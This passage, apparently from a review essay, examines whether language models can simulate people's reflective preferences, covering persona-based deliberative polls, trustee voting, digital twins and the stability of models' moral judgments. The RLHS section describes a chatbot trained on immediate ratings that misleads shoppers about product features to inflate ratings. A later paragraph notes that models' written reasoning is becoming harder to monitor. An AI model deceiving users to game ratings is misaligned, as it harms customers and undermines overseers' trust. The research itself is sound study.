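Over all eight questions, GPT-6-sol's personas were 31 percentage points away from the public on average, and no model came closer than 23 points. The personas also varied less than real people. On the environmental surveys' original questions, which had eight or nine options, two personas of the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same first and second choices 46–47% of the time, compared with 4–8% for two real people with the same characteristics.

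The personas also failed to reproduce the differences between groups. In 110 comparisons where one group of real people favored a position more than another, the personas differed in the same direction in 49 and in the opposite direction in 51. The life stories did not measurably improve accuracy. The average gap was 41 points with no persona, 30 with sex, age, education and region added, and 31 with the full story.

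An agent could start from the wrong opinion and still respond to arguments as a person would, so these results don't show how well models predict changes of opinion. But they make it risky to draw conclusions from a simulated public's final opinions.

### Debates with the other speakers removed

Jang and colleagues next put the agents into groups of six, three on each side of a question, for three rounds of debate. In each round, every agent read the whole transcript and spoke once. The agents answered the original question privately before the debate and after each round.

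The debates looked like good deliberation. Agents responded to one another, and the number of distinct reasons each agent had given rose from 2.3 after its first turn to 4.1 by the end. Nearly half the agents changed sides. The researchers ran three variations to test whether the discussion had caused this.

In the *sealed monologue*, each agent spoke for three rounds but saw only its own earlier turns. In the *re-ask* condition, agents answered the question again without speaking first. In the *restated* condition, the debate ran as before, except that one line in the first prompt reminded each agent which side it had chosen.

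| What the agent saw | Changed sides (range across the six models) |
|---|---|
| The whole debate | 41–50% |
| Only its own earlier turns | 39–44% |
| The question again, with no discussion | 5–30% |
| The whole debate, after a reminder of its starting position | 0–15% |

On average, the monologues produced almost the same final views as the debates. For example, an average of 5.7 of the six GPT-6-sol agents put the environment before growth at the end of both. The difference was largest on environmental law, the question on which the personas were most divided, but even there it was small, with averages of 2.5 agents in the debates and just under 2 in the monologues.

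The sealed monologue shows that most of the movement didn't depend on the exchange of views that the simulation was supposed to capture. The movement could still have come from reflection, since writing out reasons for three rounds is arguably a form of it, and people also change their minds on their own. But Blumenau's experiment suggests that real people respond differently to thinking alone.

On six of the seven questions that the researchers could test, rooms of six agents ended in about the same place whether the agents all started on one side, all started on the other, or were split evenly. They ended at the answer that most of the model's personas had already given in the survey, and on five of the seven questions the real public's position lay outside the range of end points. The simulation showed little path dependence because the agents kept returning to the model's own leaning,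 so the result doesn't show that deliberation leads to one answer whatever the starting point.

The restated condition makes these debates harder to use as forecasts. With GPT-6-sol, the reminder reduced the share of agents changing sides from 48% to zero. When the researchers removed an agent's own turns from the transcript before asking for its private answer, some of the change returned. How open-minded the simulated public appeared therefore depended largely on whether the experimenters included a one-line reminder.

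### The Shin-Kori poll

The real panel of 471 citizens considered whether to resume or halt construction of the two partly built reactors. The organizers surveyed the panel before it received any information, after presentations and study materials, and after a three-day discussion session. Among those who took a side, 57.0% favored resuming at the start, 59.3% after the information and 59.2% after the discussion.

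These steady percentages leave out the undecided, who fell from 35.8% of the panel to 3.3%. As a share of the whole panel, support for resuming rose from about 37% to 57%, and support for halting rose from about 28% to 39%. Mostly, people without an opinion formed one and divided between the two sides in roughly the same proportion as those who already had one.

For the simulation, Jang and colleagues built 498 agents from the records of real people who had answered the first survey, matching the panel's initial opinions, sex and age. Each agent's profile gave the person's age, sex, province, occupation and preferred party. The agents answered the question, read a short summary of each side's case, answered again, and then debated in groups of six.

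| Share favoring resumption, among those who took a side | Before information | After information | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0% | 59.3% | 59.2% |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0% | 41.0% | 44.2% |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5% | 63.3% | 45.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2% | 38.6% | 49.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7% | 34.0% | 30.6% |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4% | 34.7% | 36.9% |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0% | 61.4% | 43.0% |

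All six debates ended with a majority for halting construction, but the real panel recommended resuming it. Sealed monologues by the same agents gave results within 9 points of the debates.

Two of the rows show why a match at one moment is poor evidence of fidelity. Claude-Haiku-5.5 was the only model whose starting figure was statistically indistinguishable from the panel's, so it would have passed a test of present opinion. After its agents read the summaries, its figure fell by 17 points while the panel's rose by 2. Qwen-3.8-flash almost matched the panel after the information stage, but only because its agents started far too favorable and then moved 28 points in the wrong direction.

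The agents predicted differences between groups better than they had in the national surveys. When real support differed by more than 5 points between groups defined by sex, age, region or party, the models identified the more favorable group in at least 17 of 21 comparisons. Knowing someone's party probably helps a good deal with a question that divides the parties. The models still misjudged each group's level of support by 10 to 32 points on average.

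Failure to recall the event doesn't explain the errors either. When asked directly, every model correctly stated that the panel had recommended resuming. Replacing the reactors' name with a fictional one brought no model more than 2 points closer to the panel.

Reminding agents of the real person's first answer brought the final figures closer, to between 43% and 54%, but mostly because the agents copied that answer. When the reminder contradicted what an agent had come to favor after reading the summaries, the agent ended the debate on the reminder's side at least 88% of the time.

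### The same argument from different sources

The researchers also tested how much it mattered who made an argument. They gave each Shin-Kori agent a statement against its current position and varied only the label before the statement. With GPT-6-sol, 93% of agents switched sides when the label attributed the statement to the agent's own previous turn, 75% when there was no label, 34% when the label attributed it to an expert, and 18% when the label attributed it to another participant.

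The other models showed the same pattern to different degrees. Depending on the model, 81% to 93% of agents followed a statement they had supposedly made themselves, and 10% to 57% followed one from a fellow participant. In all six models, an argument moved fewer agents when it came from an expert than when it had no stated source.

People also respond to who is speaking, often with good reason, and nobody ran the same test on the real panel. But it would be odd for citizens to find an argument about reactor safety less persuasive after learning that a specialist had made it. This is a form of path dependence, because the response changes with the source even when the words stay the same. It may also explain why the debates and monologues produced such similar results, since a debate presents nearly every opposing argument under the label agents were least inclined to follow.

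These experiments don't rule out a simulation that could reproduce the poll. The researchers kept reasoning mode off, and an agent that worked through the arguments before answering might respond differently. Each simulated person was also based on only five facts. The simulated discussion had no expert presentations, questions to experts or moderators, but these omissions can't explain the errors that were present before it began. Individual answers from the later surveys were never released, so the researchers could compare only totals, and the panel's steady 59% could hide people switching in both directions.

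### A second poll

In *Before You Poll with LLMs*, Wali and Tayyab (2026) ran a similar test with America in One Room, the 2019 poll in Dallas. They built personas of all 526 participants from 13 attributes each, and had five somewhat older models answer before and after reading balanced briefings. The largest errors they report were on five questions about the opposing party, most of which asked whether its supporters lacked knowledge or weren't thinking clearly. Answers ran from 0 to 10, and a positive change means more hostility.

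| | Average change |
|---|---|
| Real participants | −0.21 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 |

GPT-5.1's personas became more hostile, whether they were Democrats, Republicans or independents. Three models' personas moved in the same direction as the participants but five to seven times as far, and DeepSeek's personas barely moved.

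Wali and Tayyab also replaced the briefings with encyclopedia articles about subjects such as gardening, chess and the history of pasta. After reading these, the personas from both models they tried, GPT-5.1 and Gemini, became 0.75 points less hostile, more than three times the change in real people after a weekend spent on politics. As with the sealed monologue, much of the change occurred without any relevant input.

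The intervention differed between people and models, although Wali and Tayyab describe it as the same. The Dallas participants spent four days talking to one another and questioning experts, while the personas only read. If the conversations caused most of the change in the participants, reading alone would have changed them by less than 0.21. DeepSeek's near-zero result might then be about right, and the three large changes would be even less accurate. GPT-5.1's increase in hostility would still be hard to defend, since experiments on people have seldom found that balanced information backfires.

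### Delegates and trustees

In the simulations described so far, agents can reach new opinions through argument. A more direct method is to ask the model what would be best for the person. Political theorists distinguish between delegates, who vote as their constituents would, and trustees, who vote for what they judge to be in their constituents' interests. Edmund Burke defended the trustee's role in 1774, when he told the electors of Bristol that he owed them his judgment as well as his effort.

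Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, gave language models both jobs, and compare the trustee's to Yudkowsky's idea of extrapolated volition. They had GPT-4o write biographies of a hundred varied Americans. As a delegate, a model predicted how each would vote on a policy. As a trustee, it estimated how well off the person would be after a yes vote and after a no vote, on a scale from 0 to 100, in each of six five-year periods. If $u_t$ is the estimate for period $t$, the total for one option is

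$$U(\alpha) = \sum_{t=0}^{5} \alpha^t u_t,$$

and the trustee votes for the option with the higher total. The discount factor $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. At 1, the last period counts as much as the first, and at lower values the future counts for less.

For one invented voter, limits on carbon emissions would be worth 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 over the six periods, and having no limits would be worth 60 in every period. With $\alpha = 1$ the totals are 390 and 360, so the trustee votes for limits. With $\alpha = 0.5$ they are about 97 and 118, so it votes against them. The voter and the policy are the same in both cases, so the researcher's choice of how much the future matters decides the vote.

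On questions that experts regard as settled, giving more weight to the long term generally brought votes closer to the experts' position. For instance, support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% of the profiles to nearly all of them. On contested questions, the same change brought votes closer to the model's default position. With GPT-4o, agreement with that default rose from 63% to 83%. Much of the shift came from profiles of Republicans, whose agreement rose from 19% to 62% across the models.

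A trustee that substituted its own opinion for the voter's would produce both the apparent improvement on settled questions and the apparent bias on contested ones, because every model's default position already matched the experts on the settled questions. To distinguish good judgment from substitution, researchers would need questions on which experts agree and the model's default is wrong. Among the profiles of Democrats, agreement with the default fell slightly, from 92% to 86%, which is weak evidence against pure substitution.

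The trustee's method also makes this kind of substitution easy. A persona's values affect the calculation only if the model uses them to estimate how well off the person would be. A devout voter and a secular one might agree on every consequence of a school policy but disagree about which consequences make a life go better. If the model scores both lives by its own standard, the result will be wrong even if the formula is applied correctly.

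GPT-4o and the other models in the study are now several generations old, so the exact figures probably don't describe current ones. The study also lacks a human benchmark, which is a more lasting problem. Because the voters were invented, nobody can check whether the delegate voted as they would have, or ask them whether they endorse what the trustee did. Fulay and colleagues suggest asking real people who understand the tradeoff whether they endorse the trustee's decisions.

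### Which life people would choose

The best evidence that a model can predict people's preferences comes from an experiment without any debate or persuasion. For *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) wrote 28 stories of complete lives, each a few paragraphs long, covering work, income, family, friendships, age at death and cause of death. They showed people pairs of stories with some details varied at random and asked, "Which life would you prefer for yourself?" The analysis uses almost 30,000 choices by 2,907 Americans. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 chose between the same pairs before the results were published, so it can't have learned them from its training text.

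Two randomly chosen people picked the same life 61% of the time. GPT-5.4 agreed with a randomly chosen person more often, about 66% of the time, or 68% in reasoning mode.

The model can have this advantage without knowing people better than they know themselves. When participants saw the same pair again four weeks later, they chose the same life only 74% of the time. Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that people behaved as if they had answered 30% of the questions at random, and that without this noise they would split 80 to 20 on an average pair. A model that answers consistently and usually picks the majority's choice will then predict better than a person whose answers are noisy and who may be in the minority. They estimate that GPT-5.4 picked the true majority's choice 86% of the time, or 92% in reasoning mode, though both figures have wide margins of error.

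The model also came close to predicting people's tradeoffs, which are harder to predict than which of two lives sounds better. The researchers calculated how much income people would give up for a longer life, or to avoid hardship at work. When GPT-5.4 answered directly, its valuations were within 50% of the human ones. In reasoning mode, it predicted choices slightly better but got the tradeoffs more wrong, valuing longevity at more than twice as much income as people did. But when it answered directly, its order effect was about five times as large as people's and in the opposite direction.

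Still, predicting these choices is very different from predicting idealized ones. The benchmark is what people chose after reading for a couple of minutes, without learning anything further, discussing the stories or having a contradiction pointed out. Participants did see each life as a whole, including how it ended, which no one can do when choosing a career. But they saw it from the outside, and Sobel objected that a summary may not be enough to judge a life by.

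Because the benchmark counts any departure from people's present choices as an error, it also can't show whether the model is ever right when it disagrees with them. The high value that GPT-5.4 placed on longevity in reasoning mode could be closer to what people would want on reflection, or it could just be a mistake. Abdel Haq and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet tell whether a model recovers people's preferences or repeats their biases. Researchers could investigate this by having the participants spend longer on the same pairs, perhaps with the tradeoff stated explicitly, and checking whether their choices move toward the model's.

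Finally, the model predicts the typical person. The researchers gave it each respondent's age, sex, marital status and number of children, then added their answers to eight questions about their attitudes to matters such as risk, money and long life. Neither step meaningfully changed its accuracy. Most full-information accounts are about the preferences of a particular individual, and the researchers don't claim to have shown that a model can reveal those.

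### Digital twins and individual change

A digital twin is a persona agent that represents one real person. Researchers give the model that person's past answers, and *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes the twin's task as answering new questions as the person would. The most encouraging early result came from Joon Sung Park and colleagues, who in 2024 built twins of a thousand people from long interviews. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) recounts that these twins reproduced people's survey answers almost as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later.

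Later studies measure how much of a twin's accuracy comes from knowing the individual. Many use Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of over two thousand people's answers to 500 questions that researchers can give to a twin and 88 more that they can hold back to test it. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), twins given a person's complete answers scored 0.748 on a scale where 1 is perfect accuracy. Personas given only the person's demographics scored 0.746, and random answers scored 0.629. The 0.002 gain from adding the personal answers was not statistically significant.

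*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports a similar result for personality questionnaires. The twins' scores often stayed near the population average, which kept the average error low because most people are near the average too. The twins were less reliable for people with unusually high or low scores, for whom individual predictions would be most useful. The problem may be how models use people's earlier answers. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) argues that more data won't help much unless the twin can identify which of those answers are relevant to the new question.

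To predict an idealized preference, a twin must also change as its person would. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* built twins of 341 participants in a study of how people's beliefs respond to the opinions around them. The twins changed their answers to match those of others more often than the people had. This seems to conflict with the behavior of the Shin-Kori agents, which discounted what other participants told them. The results may differ because the twins saw other people's opinions, whereas the Shin-Kori agents saw an argument with a label, but nobody has tested the two designs side by side.

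*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) uses replies from an online forum where people post an opinion, invite counterarguments, and formally acknowledge any reply that changes their view. The researchers collected 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one that had changed the poster's view and one that hadn't. Eight models then played the original poster and judged every reply separately.

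The models were wrong about 41–46% of the replies, compared with about half for random guessing. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite accepted about three-quarters of the replies that hadn't persuaded the real poster, while GLM-4.7 rejected about three-fifths of those that had. Despite these opposite errors, the models agreed with one another considerably more than they agreed with people.

People were more likely to change their minds when a reply brought in material the original post hadn't mentioned, while the models favored replies that stayed close to the post. This is a serious weakness in a test of the information condition, because the test gives people something they hadn't considered. However, the models had no information about the poster beyond a single post, and some replies may have failed only because the poster never read them. A human judge might also have found the task difficult.

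*Digital Twins for Opinion Dynamics* (2026) provides some evidence on the other side. It reports that agents modeled on real Twitter users, and connected as those users were, reproduced how individual and collective opinions developed over time. Unlike in the survey studies, the users' personal characteristics were essential to this result. But if most users kept posting the same opinions, an agent could do well by predicting no change. The users who changed their minds are the informative cases, and even they didn't necessarily do so under better conditions.

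Household panels could provide a better test. *Synthetic Personalities* points out that panels interview the same people for years and record events in their lives, so they show how a person's values and opinions shift. A researcher could give a twin a person's answers up to the year they had a child or lost a job, and ask it to predict their answers for the next year. An accurate prediction would be good evidence about lived experience, which is close to what the acquaintance condition requires.

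### Judging advice after seeing the consequences

In another approach, the model simulates what would happen to a person, and someone else makes the judgment. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) develops this approach to train chatbots that give advice. People usually rate advice as soon as they receive it. With hindsight simulation, the rater first sees what the person decided and a simulated account of how it turned out.

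The reason for waiting is that a rating given on the spot depends on what the rater expects, and the chatbot can influence that. Let $s$ be the state of the world and $U(s)$ how well things go for the user in that state. Let $b$ be the rater's beliefs after the conversation and $w$ the forecast of a separate simulator. The two kinds of rating then correspond to

$$V_{\text{immediate}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}\left[U(s)\right], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim w}\left[U(s)\right].$$

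A chatbot can raise the first value by making $b$ too optimistic, for example by assuring a customer that a television has a feature it lacks. It can't raise the second this way, because the simulator's forecast doesn't depend on what the chatbot said. If the forecast is inaccurate, the chatbot may learn from some of the simulator's mistakes, but it still has no incentive to mislead anyone.

Liang and colleagues tested two versions of a shopping chatbot with 200 people. Each participant had a requirement to meet, such as 8K resolution in a television, and had to ask the chatbot about features they couldn't see. They rated the chatbot, learned whether anything they had bought met the requirement, and rated the chatbot again. Buyers could then return the item, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

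| How the chatbot was trained | First rating (out of 5) | Rating after learning the outcome | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| On immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| On ratings after simulated outcomes | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

The two chatbots' first ratings are nearly the same, but their later ratings clearly differ. This is the simplest case of the information condition. The disappointed customers had wanted the television as the chatbot described it, so they are in much the same position as the man who mixed petrol with tonic.

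The experiment works partly because it avoids the difficult questions. The researchers assigned each requirement, so participants didn't have to work out what they wanted. Whether a television has 8K resolution is also a matter of fact. Participants learned the true outcome rather than a simulated one. Simulated outcomes were used only in training, where a language model also acted as the rater.

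To advise someone on whether to move to another city, a simulator has to predict, among other things, how that particular person would come to feel about living there. Digital twins have so far mostly lacked this ability. A person who reads the simulator's account of their future can still reject it, but the speed-dating experiments suggest that people are poor judges of which descriptions will help them predict their own feelings.

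### Surfacing arguments without forecasting anyone's mind

Jang and colleagues suggest another use for simulated debates. Their agents predicted public opinion poorly but produced varied arguments for both sides, which people could read before making up their own minds. A simulation can therefore be useful for surfacing arguments even if it fails to forecast how people's preferences would change.

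Alssadi, Alawaji and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Alternative-Based Information Systems for Deliberative Polling using an Agentic Simulator*, built a simulation that doesn't attempt a forecast at all. Each agent receives a number between −1 and 1 at the start and votes yes if it is positive and no if it is negative, whatever it reads. Agents can reuse an existing justification for their vote or write a new one, and the system recommends a short list of justifications to each voter who comes after. The researchers measure the list's coverage for each side of the question:

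$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{distinct reasons in the list}}{\text{distinct reasons that voters have given so far}}.$$

If voters on one side have given 20 distinct reasons and the list contains 15 of them, its coverage is 0.75. No agent can be persuaded, so the simulation shows nothing about what informed voters would want, but it can show which ways of choosing the list leave reasons out. For example, Alssadi and colleagues found that a coordinated group of voters could make coverage collapse by flooding the system, and that giving more weight to links between arguments that many voters had made reduced the damage.

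This addresses the problem of selected facts. A simulated debate could help the committee behind a deliberative poll notice an argument that its briefing had missed. It wouldn't matter much if the agent that made the argument was a poor simulation of a sixty-year-old from Busan, because readers could judge the argument for themselves.

However, coverage only counts reasons that someone in the simulation has given. A list can score a perfect 1 and still omit a consideration that matters a great deal to people the model represents badly. Jang and colleagues couldn't check for this, because their surveys recorded what Koreans thought and not why. Researchers could collect reasons from real citizens, including those with unusual views, as a benchmark, and count how many of those reasons the agents failed to produce.

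## Models as the subjects: what reflection, debate and demands for consistency do to their judgments

When a model simulates a person's reflection, its own tendencies in reflecting can affect the result. Jang and colleagues' persona agents, for example, kept drifting toward the answer their model already favored. Suppose a model becomes more willing to sacrifice one person for five whenever it reasons for longer. If someone uses it to work out what their cautious grandmother would think after a month of reflection, the simulated grandmother will probably become more willing too, and the result won't show whether the change is hers or the model's.

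Researchers can measure these tendencies by leaving out the persona and asking for the model's own judgment with and without the condition they want to test. This doesn't require a human benchmark, since the results are only about the model. Because a model's answers also vary by chance, researchers need to ask the same question several times.

### Reasoning before answering

Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, had five models each judge 100 scenarios with reasoning mode off or at its minimum, and again with it on at a light setting. The scenarios included trolley problems, harmless taboo violations, and current disputes such as predictive policing. For each one, the model gave a yes-or-no verdict and named the ethical framework behind it, such as utilitarian (judging acts by their total consequences) or deontological (judging them by duties and rules).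 Madur asked each question three times and used the majority answer. Reasoning length is measured in tokens (words or parts of words).

| Model | Average length of reasoning | Verdicts that changed | Framework labels that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% | 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5 | 2,639 | 9% | 15% |

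All five models changed the label more often than the verdict. A model might condemn the same act both times, but label its justification utilitarian when it answers at once and deontological after reasoning. This suggests reasoning mode changes the justification more than the judgment. However, the models chose from six labels and only two verdicts, so the labels could vary more. Even when Madur kept the settings the same, a model's three answers differed in label on 4 to 22 of the 100 scenarios and in verdict on up to 7, so some of the changes in the table are probably noise.

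The amount of reasoning also differed 80-fold between models. Claude Sonnet's 33 tokens amount to a sentence or two, so its near-perfect stability could mean that its judgments survive reflection or that it hardly reflected. Length doesn't fully explain stability, though, since Gemini wrote 16 times as much as Claude Sonnet and changed just as few verdicts.

Madur also found weak evidence that reasoning makes models agree more with each other. Without reasoning, all five models agreed on 79 of the 100 scenarios. On the other 21, an average of 5.4 of the ten pairs of models agreed without reasoning, and 6.7 agreed with it. Agreement rose on ten of these scenarios and fell on four. The increase is statistically significant before correcting for the roughly 20 comparisons in the study (p = 0.026), but not after, and the confidence interval for another measure of agreement includes zero.

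Another problem is that the 21 scenarios were chosen because the models had disagreed on them once, so we should expect somewhat more agreement the next time by chance alone. The opposite happened on the other scenarios, where four of the 79 unanimous verdicts stopped being unanimous. Running the models twice without reasoning would show how much of the narrowing comes from selection.

Reasoning may have made some models more even-handed. Madur included ten cases in three versions each, which differed only in details such as someone's nationality or religion. With reasoning, the number of cases in which the verdict depended on the version fell from three to one for DeepSeek, and from two to one each for GPT-5.5 and Qwen. This is an improvement under the impartiality condition, but it amounts to four cases across three models.

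A model's written reasoning may not show why its judgment changed. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that recent models can solve harder problems without writing out the steps, so their written reasoning is becoming a less complete record of how they reach answers.

### Debates between models

Debate might be a better form of reflection, since another model can raise points that the first one missed. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, tested it on 1,000 everyday dilemmas from "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose the posts on which human commenters disagreed most. In a typical debate, two models could each blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or ask for more information.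 If they disagreed, they read each other's explanations and answered again, for up to four rounds. The three main models, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are several generations old.

In one format, both models answered at the same time in each round.

| Debate | Agreed immediately | Share of all dilemmas on which each model revised its first verdict |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and Claude | 66% | GPT-4.1 3.1%, Claude 28.2% |
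| GPT-4.1 and Gemini | 54% | GPT-4.1 0.6%, Gemini 41.2% |
| Claude and Gemini | 53% | Claude 34.1%, Gemini 33.3% |

These revision rates include dilemmas on which the models agreed immediately and had nothing to debate. GPT-4.1 and Gemini initially disagreed on 464 dilemmas. Gemini revised its verdict on about 89% of those, while GPT-4.1 revised its verdict on six dilemmas in total. If both were following the better argument, GPT-4.1 would have had it almost every time, which seems unlikely on questions that divide human readers.

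In the other format, the models took turns, so the second speaker saw the first speaker's verdict before giving its own. Debates between Claude and GPT-4.1 ended in agreement within one round nearly 90% of the time when Claude spoke first, compared with 40% when GPT-4.1 did. GPT-4.1 had rarely changed its verdict in the simultaneous debates, but it usually agreed with Claude when it spoke second.

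To explain this, Sachdeva and van Nuenen separated a model's *inertia*, its tendency to repeat its own last verdict, from its *conformity*, its tendency to give verdicts that others have given. Each possible verdict $v$ receives a score,

$$\text{score}(v) = B_m(v) + D(v) + I_m\, s(v) + E_m\, e(v) + W_m\, w(v),$$

and verdicts with higher scores are more likely. Here $B_m(v)$ is how much model $m$ favors that verdict in general, and $D(v)$ is how much the dilemma invites it. The model's inertia is $I_m$, which counts only if $v$ is the verdict it gave in the previous round (then $s(v)$ is 1, and otherwise 0). The last two terms are for conformity: $e(v)$ is the number of times other models gave verdict $v$ in earlier rounds, $w(v)$ is the number of times they gave it earlier in the same round, and $E_m$ and $W_m$ are how much each of those times adds.

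The fitted values are easiest to read as multipliers on the odds of choosing a verdict.

| Model | Having given the verdict last round | Each time another model gave it in an earlier round | Each time another model gave it earlier in the same round |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8.31 | 1.30 | 9.20 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.39 | 1.47 | 1.03 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.76 | 0.99 | 5.21 |

Suppose each model, when answering alone, has a 50% chance of blaming the narrator of a story. If the previous speaker has just blamed the narrator, the chance rises to about 90% for GPT-4.1 and 84% for Gemini, but only to 51% for Claude. The second speaker in the first round has not yet given a verdict, so no inertia offsets the conformity. In a simultaneous debate, GPT-4.1 gives its first verdict before it sees any other answer, and then mostly keeps it.

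GPT-4.1 conformed because of the order of speaking, which is a clear case of path dependence. The persuasiveness of the first speaker's explanation doesn't account for it, because in the simultaneous debates GPT-4.1 received the same kind of explanation one round later and almost never changed its verdict.

In debates that moved from disagreement to agreement, the values the two models appealed to became 30–60% more similar, compared with 6–17% in debates that never reached agreement. The models may have come to share each other's reasons, but a model that adopts another's verdict has also seen the other's explanation, and can repeat its reasons whether or not they caused the change.

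Instructions affected how often the models revised their verdicts, but not which ones revised most. When Sachdeva and van Nuenen told them to give consensus as much weight as getting the verdict right, all three revised more often, and GPT-4.1 was still the least flexible. The models didn't agree more often, apparently because they often switched to new verdicts that still didn't match.

### The same story told differently

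In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, the same two researchers (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) then tested how models respond to changes that shouldn't matter. Four models judged 2,939 dilemmas from the forum, along with rewritten versions that kept the underlying conflict. Some versions changed a trivial detail such as the weather, some retold the story from another point of view, and some added a sentence that made the narrator look better or worse. For a smaller sample, the researchers left the story alone and changed how they asked for a verdict.

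| What changed | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the same question again) | 8.3% |
| A trivial detail | 7.5% |
| One persuasive sentence | 10.8% |
| The point of view | 24.3% |
| The instructions moved to a separate message | 22.5% |
| The model explained itself before giving a verdict | 22.8% |
| No instruction to give a verdict | 55.0% |

Trivial details had no more effect than repeating the question. Retelling the story in the third person, or in the first person without the forum's usual language, had a much larger effect. So did moving the instructions, although the models read the same words. The 55% in the last row is probably too high, because the models answered with general advice and another model had to classify it. Two people who classified a sample of those answers agreed on only 66% of them.

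One narrator had tried to talk his girlfriend out of drinking tea because caffeine makes her anxious. Three of the four models said no one was at fault. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva then replaced the closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here," and three of the four blamed him. People might also hear that sentence as defensive. But this was an extreme case. Across all the stories, such sentences raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by only 1.9 percentage points.

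Four models built for longer reasoning changed 19.4% of their verdicts when the way of asking changed, about the same share as ordinary models. The reasoning models checked or reconsidered their conclusions in nearly half of their reasoning texts. On scenarios where a model did so under all three ways of asking, its verdicts matched 38% of the time, compared with 76% where it never did. The models tended to check themselves on the same scenarios, and ambiguity probably causes both the checking and the instability, so the difference doesn't mean that checking made the verdicts unstable.

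The study has no human comparison group, so it doesn't show that models are more sensitive to wording than people are. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that order and wording affected philosophers' judgments too. But when someone uses a model to idealize a person's judgments, the model's sensitivity to wording adds to the person's own. If a quarter of the verdicts depend on the narrator's point of view, a researcher who tries only one wording can't tell what reflection contributed.

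### Whether models yield to good and bad pressure alike

A model that never changed its answers would pass all these tests, but it would be useless for studying reflection, where a model should change its answers when it has good reasons to. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, tried to measure whether nine models do this. They took factual and moral questions with two possible answers from standard benchmarks, and placed a note before each question saying that experts or most respondents favored one of the answers. They counted a note as helpful if the favored answer was the benchmark's and misleading otherwise.

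The *beneficial compliance rate* (BCR) is how often a model that was wrong by the benchmark corrected itself after a helpful note. The *harmful compliance rate* (HCR) is how often a model that was right gave up its answer after a misleading one. Their ratio,

$$A = \frac{\text{BCR}}{\text{HCR}},$$

is above 1 if the model is selective in the right direction. These are the results for the most strongly worded notes, averaged over the nine models:

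| Questions | BCR | HCR | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 40.2% | 31.8% | 1.58 |
| Moral | 36.8% | 37.1% | 1.04 |

On factual questions, the models were somewhat selective about which notes they followed, and the most knowledgeable models were the most selective. GPT-4o was more than three times as likely to accept a correction as to be misled. But three of the nine models followed misleading notes at least as readily as helpful ones. On moral questions, Kim and Flanigan conclude that the models comply blindly with pressure from any direction.

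That conclusion is doubtful, because the models gave the benchmark's moral answer only 50.3% of the time before they saw any note, about what random guessing would give. In both situations that Kim and Flanigan count, the note contradicts the answer the model has just given. If the benchmark's moral answers are unrelated to the model's own views, labeling some of these notes helpful and others misleading is like sorting them at random, and the two rates will be about equal. A ratio near 1 is therefore weak evidence about whether the models can tell good moral pressure from bad.

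On average, the models gave up more than a third of their moral answers after a note that offered no reasons. The rate of compliance with misleading notes ranged from about 10% for Llama-3.1-70B to 68% for GPT-4o-mini.

Kim and Flanigan also asked the models to write a sentence or two of reasoning first, and both moral rates rose to about 51%. When they let GPT-4o reason at any length, it gave in to misleading notes from moral authorities 56% of the time, up from 10%. Reflection seems to have increased undue influence here, although people usually expect it to protect them. In a sample of moral cases where a model gave in, about 82% of the reasoning texts used the note's claim as part of the argument, for example by treating what is common as a sign of what is acceptable. Telling the models to judge independently reduced harmful compliance to 16%, but it also reduced beneficial compliance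 to 17%. These are mostly older models, and current ones may resist better.

Some evidence suggests that models distinguish good pressure from bad on factual questions, but there is no good evidence either way on moral ones. Kim and Flanigan's notes contained endorsements rather than arguments. A better test would give a model a sound argument and a flawed one for the same conclusion, then do the same for the opposite conclusion. People on both sides of the issue would first have to agree on which arguments were flawed.

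*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) came closer to testing reasons by adding details that many people consider morally relevant. In one dilemma, the only way to save some hostages is to kill a gang leader. The paper varied dilemmas like this by spelling out the harm prevented, describing the victims' suffering vividly, or turning the strangers into the decision-maker's family. With these changes, nearly all of the 22 models became more willing to break the moral rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points.

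The vivid version resembles a very small-scale form of the acquaintance condition, while the family version works against impartiality. It isn't obvious which of these changes should count as improvements under a theory of idealized preferences. Firth's ideal observer imagines every fact vividly but also feels no passion that would bias the verdict, and descriptions of terrified screams may affect both the vividness and the passion.

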